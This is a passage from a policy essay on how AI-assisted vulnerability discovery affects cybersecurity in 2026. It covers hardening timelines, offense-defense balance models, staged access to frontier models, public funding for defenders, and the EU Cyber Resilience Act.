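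If an emergency halved installation times, the estimates would fall to between 10 and 30 months for company networks and between 3.5 and 11 years for control systems. Both would still exceed a six-month head start. On company networks, checking and installation together would take most of the remaining time. For utilities, replacing equipment would still be the longest stage.

An urgent threat also doesn't give an organization more staff. Some water utilities left their controllers exposed despite years of government warnings. And hurrying may cause outages, as it did in November when the NSA patched its internal network. An emergency would probably speed up hardening most at organizations that already have the people and money but are using them for other work.

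### Whether the successes will generalize

The estimates may also be too short. Google, Apple, Cloudflare and Mozilla are among the most capable technology companies, and they chose projects that suited them. Companies that tried something similar and gave up are less likely to have written about it. The UK defence laboratory's study of CHERI is an exception, since it reports that many of its teams had to scale back their projects.

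*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that catching up with today's good practice won't be enough for "trailing-edge" organizations, which don't yet follow it, because AI makes attacks faster and helps attackers find several ways into the same target. These organizations have further to go than the leaders did and fewer people to do the work.

Median patching times can also mislead, because half of all cases take longer and attackers can look for the slowest. About half of PHP websites run versions too old to receive the October patch, so they would remain unprotected however quickly PHP's developers released it.

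There is more reason for optimism about automatically updated software, because its vendors have already shown that they can move quickly when they have to. The other two groups depend on thousands of separate organizations, many of which lack the advantages that made the successes possible, so hardening each group will probably take longer than the middle of its estimated range.

### Published forecasts

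Few experts have published estimates of how long hardening will take, and most of these estimates are about when defenders in general will catch up. In July 2026 experts told Axios that attackers would start automating two to three years before defenders saw gains from AI. The security writer Daniel Miessler forecasts that attackers will have the advantage for three to five years, and for much longer against less advanced teams.

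Miessler reasons that defenders know their own systems best, but that AI can't yet keep track of everything about an entire company. Better models could shorten the time he forecasts. They would not help a company whose records are missing or wrong, which may be why he expects weaker teams to take longer.

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a consultation of experts for US policymakers, describes the move to an environment that favours defenders as a task for "the next several years". One reason is that defensive work has to fit into complex systems and organizations, so AI can't speed it up as easily as an attacker's work.

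All three forecasts roughly match or somewhat exceed the range of one to three years for company networks. They support that range only weakly, because they concern the balance between attackers and defenders, not how long a particular project takes.

Two published targets are more specific. Bradley and Sastry allow three to five years to translate 100 million lines of open-source code, and acknowledge that their plan doesn't directly solve how to get organizations to install the translated code. According to van Deursen's *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, a Microsoft job advertisement gives a more ambitious target of replacing the company's C and C++, about a billion lines, by 2030, at a rate of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code".

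Van Deursen admires the ambition but calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers could modernize such a large program in months. The slow pace of human review supports his view. An engineer who did nothing but review code, at 100 lines an hour, could read about 15,000 lines in a month, or 1.5% of the program's million lines, so machines would have to check the rest.

In May 2026 Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks estimated that organizations had three to five months before AI-driven exploits started to become normal, according to Entrepreneur's *Companies Only Have 3-5 Months to Outpace AI-Driven Cyberattacks*. That period ended between August and October. The PaperCut attack happened during that period, but one large campaign does not show that such attacks have become normal.

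In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, so they benefit if customers act quickly. CSIS also wants everyone who uses business software to strengthen their defenses, ideally within a few months. In that time, an organization can install urgent patches, require a second proof of identity at login and disconnect exposed equipment, but replacing old code or controllers would take far longer.

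## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI

Miessler and the National Academies both expect the balance to move towards defenders within several years, but other experts doubt it. *Offense dominance* is the view that a given advance helps attackers more than defenders, even when both have it. If AI helps attackers more in this way, defenders will be worse off once everyone has the same models, and giving defenders a head start only postpones the damage. If it doesn't, the worst period should end once defenders have had time to use the new tools.

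### The case for offense dominance

An attacker needs only one way in, while defenders have to close every one. Suppose a company has 50 systems on the internet, and each has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that a particular attacker can exploit. If the chances are independent, the attacker has a 64% chance of getting into at least one system. If a better AI model raises the chance for each system to 5%, the attacker's overall chance rises to 92%.

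*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists nine such advantages for attackers. For example, attackers also choose whom to attack and when, while defenders have more bureaucracy. Defenders' work also has to be more reliable, because a hospital may have to postpone operations if a patch fails, whereas a criminal whose exploit fails can try another company.

Defenders' work can help attackers too. A patch reveals the flaw it fixes, as shown by the exploits built from Firefox's public fixes. Companies often take months to install a patch, which gives attackers time to exploit the flaw.

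Nobody can withdraw a released open-weight model if it turns out to be dangerous. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes October 2026, the month of the PHP flaws, as when AI's cyber risks started to materialize. But he takes the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system is working.

Cyberattacks have so far done less lasting damage than many people feared. Russia's attacks on Ukrainian communications and power at the start of the 2022 invasion had limited effects, and Ukraine recovered quickly. In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue that human labour was the constraint, because attack teams could prepare only so many targets at once and needed time to replace tools they had used. AI could remove those limits, so they propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If a power company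 needs three days to restore service and attackers can disrupt it every two days, the company never fully recovers. This is a forecast about future wars, however, and the past attacks they review mostly did limited damage.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, warned that a "vulnerability tsunami" was a few months away and that "there won't be enough time to patch critical infrastructure", The Express reported on November 14, as quoted by Hendrix and Faler (2026) in *Bugmageddon?*. In June he had predicted that open-weight models could gain advanced hacking abilities within seven to ten months, according to Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026). That would be between late January and late April 2027.

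Clinton seems to think the attackers' advantage is temporary. *Anthropic warns of growing cyber threat as AI discovers software vulnerabilities* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Clinton expected stability to return after about a year and a half. He advised organizations to block outside access to their most sensitive networks and concentrate on basic security practices until then.

### The case for defenders

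Defenders can search a program's source code before release, while attackers often have only the finished product. Flaws removed before release never reach customers, so they leave no patch gap. Defenders can also remove whole classes of flaw, as Android's developers did with memory errors in new code, and attackers can do nothing equivalent.

Defenders also control the network on which an attack takes place. They can slow down suspicious connections and require a person's approval before anyone deletes important files, as Lohn (2025) points out in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Defenders can run powerful AI on large servers, while an intruder may have to use a small model to avoid setting off alarms. Attackers often work slowly for the same reason, according to *Defending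 Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025).

An attacker who needs only one flaw to get in may still have to pass several layers of defense. Suppose a network has five layers and each stops half of the attacks that reach it, so 3% get through. If AI lets attackers pass each layer 70% of the time, 17% get through, and the network needs about ten layers to bring the figure back to 3%, which is expensive but possible. The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, which may not be true if one stolen password opens several of them.

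Mozilla makes the most confident case for defenders. After fixing the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found in Firefox, it wrote that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs it had seen. If so, AI is finding flaws that experts would have found with more time, rather than a new kind that nobody can defend against.

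In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier agreed with Mozilla, provided that defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly. Firefox meets that condition because it normally updates itself, but much other software doesn't. In October, Anthropic (2026) said that its partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but acknowledged that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

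In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued more generally for deliberately speeding up technologies that favor defense, instead of slowing down or speeding up all technology. He calls this "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive, among other things. The idea appeals to people who distrust central control, because a society with good defenses has less need to police what everyone builds.

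*You don't understand the offense-defense balance* objects that a technology rarely favours one side by nature. Anti-ballistic missiles are defensive, but they can be very destabilizing, for instance if they make a country think it could strike first and survive the response. The essay still considers some defensive acceleration promising. In software, Buterin's argument is strongest for memory-safe code and proofs of correctness, which nobody can use to break into systems. It is weaker for AI that finds flaws, since attackers can use it too.

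### Why more searching can help attackers first

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens when both sides invest more, and conclude that attackers tend to gain at first and defenders later. They compare this to building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border does little good because attackers can go around it, but doubling its length covers the whole border and makes it much more than twice as useful.

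Suppose a software program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have probability p of finding any given flaw. They search independently, and defenders fix every flaw they find. Attackers can use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss, so on average they have 100 × p × (1 − p) usable flaws.

If p is 0.1, attackers find ten flaws and defenders have fixed one of those, which leaves nine that attackers can use. If better tools raise p to 0.5 for both sides, attackers find 50 and defenders have fixed 25 of those, which leaves 25. At 0.9, attackers find 90, but defenders have fixed 81 of those, which again leaves nine.

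The formula assumes that every fix reaches every machine. If a typical machine has only half of the fixes installed, attackers have 100 × p × (1 − p/2) flaws to use against it. They have even more if they can also learn about every fixed flaw from its patch:

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | All fixes installed | Half installed | Half installed, and patches reveal flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.5 | 14 |
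| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 | 54 |

If owners install half the fixes and patches reveal nothing, attackers gain from every improvement in the tools, up to p = 1. If patches do reveal flaws, the number of flaws attackers can exploit peaks at about 56 when p is 0.75 and falls only slightly, to 50, at p = 1. If patches reveal nothing, owners would have to install about 91% of fixes to be as safe at p = 1, when a search finds every flaw, as they were at p = 0.1. A self-updating browser can reach that level, but a water utility with abandoned controllers can't.

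A head start also helps defenders much less when owners install patches slowly. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and defenders with a better model find 90 of them while attackers independently find 50. If owners install every fix, attackers have an average of five usable flaws left, compared with 25 if defenders had also found only 50. If owners install half the fixes, the averages are 27.5 and 37.5.

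A newer model, in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), also treats finding and installing fixes as separate steps. In one example, attackers' activity grows at a net rate of 0.15, while defenders discover flaws at 0.25 and patch them at 0.20. Attackers use 34 exploits in total before defenders get the problem under control. Doubling both sides' capabilities raises the attackers' rate to 0.55, discovery to 0.50 and patching to 1.20. The attackers' rate now exceeds the discovery rate, and the expected number of exploits has no limit.

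The outcome depends on the slower of the two defensive steps, discovery and patching, so speeding up the faster one doesn't help. In the example, discovery becomes the slower step. For open-source maintainers in 2026, patching was the slower step because AI had sped up discovery far more.

### Whether flaws run out

Garfinkel and Dafoe's result depends on the number of vulnerabilities being limited. In 2014 the security expert Dan Geer asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense, and Schneier raised much the same question that year. If they are sparse, each repair brings a program noticeably closer to having none, but if they are dense, attackers will find others even after defenders fix hundreds.

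An early test weakly supported the optimists. In 2006 Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter published a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security. Reports of flaws in its original code declined over seven and a half years, but slowly, and half of those flaws took at least 2.6 years to find.

Mozilla's experience suggests that nobody can tell when the last flaw in a given version of Firefox is gone, although the number of flaws is certainly finite. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an older Claude model led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Two versions later, Mythos Preview found 271 more flaws, and a third model might find another batch. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, nevertheless thinks it is settled that defenders gain more. According to The Next Web, he called the defects "finite" and said defenders can "finally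 find them all".

Some projects seem to be running out of bugs that are easy to find. Recent bug reports for Curl have been less serious than earlier ones, and Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, sees signs that the surge in AI-prompted patches has peaked, according to an article in The Register that Hendrix and Faler cite. If both trends continue, they will be better evidence for Holley's view than any single large batch of fixes.

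Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model leaves out the new flaws that programs gain as people change them. If AI made defenders find each flaw ten times as quickly but also led programmers to add ten times as many, a program would have as many flaws as before. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage only if they can find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

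The balance also depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. In 2005 Eric Rescorla argued that attackers would rarely rediscover a flaw that defenders had found, so fixing it would protect almost nobody. A 2017 RAND study lent this some support, estimating that within a year, outsiders discover only about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical secret stockpile.

AI seems to be making separate groups more likely to find the same flaws. Calif and OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw in PHP on the same day, and Anthropic and OpenAI separately found the same weaknesses in current cryptography. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculated that such overlap favours defenders, because each fix is more likely to remove a flaw that attackers would have used. In the extreme case where both sides find exactly the same flaws and every owner installs every fix, attackers have no flaws left to exploit.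 But if owners are slow to patch, overlap also makes it more likely that attackers already know about the flaw.

### Different attacks have different balances

The balance also depends on what an attacker wants. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2016) examines Stuxnet, the US-Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear enrichment programme, and gives three reasons to doubt that attackers have a general advantage. A cheap attack may achieve little of value, so costs alone don't show who is ahead. The outcome depends heavily on how skilled each organization is. And attackers have less of an advantage against physical equipment than against information networks.

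Slayton concludes in a policy brief for the Belfer Center that the balance between attackers and defenders is meaningful only for particular operations, goals and adversaries. This is a useful correction to sweeping claims about cyberspace, but it should not reassure a utility with controllers on the public internet. The water attacks of July 2026 caused flooding and a loss of pressure with far less effort than Stuxnet required.

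Lohn reaches a similar conclusion about AI. If AI made all cybersecurity work cheaper, defenders would save more money because they spend more. But attackers could use their savings to attack more often. If the result were more stolen data and shorter power cuts, a bank and a power company could reasonably disagree about which side had gained.

A criminal's profits matter as well. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes a game in which the defender first decides how much to spend on testing and repair, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for flaws. If the defender finds flaws three times as fast as the attacker, the attacker finds a given flaw first only a quarter of the time. Quick repairs after a break-in lower the profit further. Some criminals would give up or choose an easier target, but a government preparing for war might keep trying.

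Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* looks at the internet as a whole, where insecure technical standards and the spread of insecure connected devices create risks for everyone. That view is compatible with Mozilla's success, because AI can make Firefox safer while the average home router becomes easier to attack.

### Staged access

*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) defends staged access as a way to gain time but acknowledges that it delays the benefits of new models, makes developers' claims harder to check, and divides organizations into those with access and those without. The first members of Project Glasswing were mostly large US firms.

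Large firms can also make better use of access. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos found, according to Hendrix and Faler. A small credit union benefits when the bank's software suppliers fix products that both institutions use, but it can't hire that many people to fix its own systems.

Staged access also gives a few AI companies the power to decide who can defend themselves properly. They could favour their own customers or overlook defenders they have never heard of. If a government held that power instead, defenders could still lose an essential tool because of a political decision, as the US directive to suspend access to Fable 5 showed.

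Wider access would spread that power but make misuse more likely. If each organization has a one in 1,000 chance per year of letting an attacker use its account, the chance of at least one such incident among 200 organizations is about 18% a year. Among 10,000, an incident is almost certain. But a developer can close a stolen account, so occasional misuse may be acceptable if wider access helps thousands more defenders. A leak of the model itself would be much worse, because nobody could undo it.

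Developers can also delay a release. On November 30 Anthropic announced that it would hold back its latest model for at least six weeks to develop protections against unauthorized hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Six weeks is about a fifth of the time by which open-weight models trail the leading models at hacking. A delay helps defenders most if they can use the model while others wait, and it doesn't bind other developers.

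Banning open-weight models would go further, but even Anthropic opposes that. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main worry is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the US, whether or not they publish them. Banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models wouldn't prevent that, and criminals would ignore the ban.

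### Paying for triage and distribution

Access to a model doesn't give a hospital anyone to operate it. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to organize the rest of the work, much as the US did with Covid-19 vaccines in Operation Warp Speed. They divide it into three parts:

1. *Triage* decides whom to help first. One approach is to start with suppliers that serve many customers, such as cloud companies. Another is to start where a failure would do the most harm, such as in water and power.
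2. *Translation* turns a general AI model into a tool that works in a particular setting. National laboratories could test it on realistic simulations of control systems before anyone uses it in a real plant.
3. *Distribution* gets the tool into use, with engineers who work alongside the staff of each organization.

Some efforts to help defenders are already under way. ARPA-H is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment, and one team is building simulations of whole hospitals. Anthropic began offering models and on-site engineers to defenders of operational technology in October.

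Each part also has drawbacks. Helping large suppliers first reaches many customers quickly, but it makes them more dependent on a few companies, whose failures would then affect everyone. Starting with water and power is fairer to the people most at risk but much slower, because staff need to know how to supervise the tools, and training enough people could take years. AI tools can also bring vulnerabilities of their own.

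OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* (August 2026) asks governments to fund this kind of help, starting with essential services that lack staff or money. One objection is that public money rewards organizations for neglecting their security. That is a good reason not to subsidize a profitable software company, but residents of a small town have little control over their water utility's budget and would suffer if it failed. Another objection is that much of the money could go to the companies that signed the letter. Governments could reduce that risk by paying for verified repairs instead of AI credits.

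Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that banks and pension funds contribute too, because they would lose money if widely used software failed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Anthropic's Mythos is here* compares the task to the Y2K problem, when governments and companies spent heavily to repair old software before January 1, 2000. But they knew that deadline years in advance, and nobody was trying to exploit the flaws.

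Lohn would fund two technologies with more lasting benefits. One is provable security, of the kind seL4 offers. The other is *live patching*, which installs a fix without restarting the system. The results in the table depend heavily on the share of fixes that owners install, and live patching could raise that share. It wouldn't help with equipment whose manufacturer no longer makes patches, and owners would still have to test each fix.

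### Legal duties and the Cyber Resilience Act

Governments can also require security instead of paying for it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products sold in the EU that have software or a network connection. Manufacturers must design these products securely and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The Act also requires automatic updates by default where they are suitable, as they are for a home router but usually not for an industrial controller.

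From September 2026, the Act requires companies to report flaws that attackers are already using, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Its other main requirements apply from December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Software companies rarely pay for the damage their flaws cause, and the Act addresses this problem, which voluntary requests like CISA's memory-safety roadmaps left untouched.

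The Act comes late, however. If open-weight models match today's best closed ones at hacking by mid-2027, attackers will have had that capability for about half a year when the main duties begin. Most of those duties won't apply to products already on the market by then, unless the manufacturer substantially changes them. A factory can keep using an old controller for another 15 years. The Act requires manufacturers to provide patches, but it doesn't require the factory to install them.

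Small manufacturers may find compliance hardest. A large company can spread the cost of tests and documents over millions of products, while a small one may leave the market, which would give the largest companies even more power. The Act exempts volunteers who publish open-source software without commercial purposes, and sets lighter duties for organizations that support such projects. Manufacturers that use the volunteers' code are still responsible for their own products, so they may send more reports and questions to already overloaded maintainers. A manufacturer that fixes a flaw in that code must share the relevant code or documentation with the maintainers, which could save them some work, but the Act doesn't require manufacturers to pay them.

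Bahrami and colleagues also call for minimum security standards for US companies. The EPA's failed attempt to require checks of water systems shows that such rules need a firm legal basis. They also need funding, because a utility that can't afford a security engineer can't hire one even if the law requires it.
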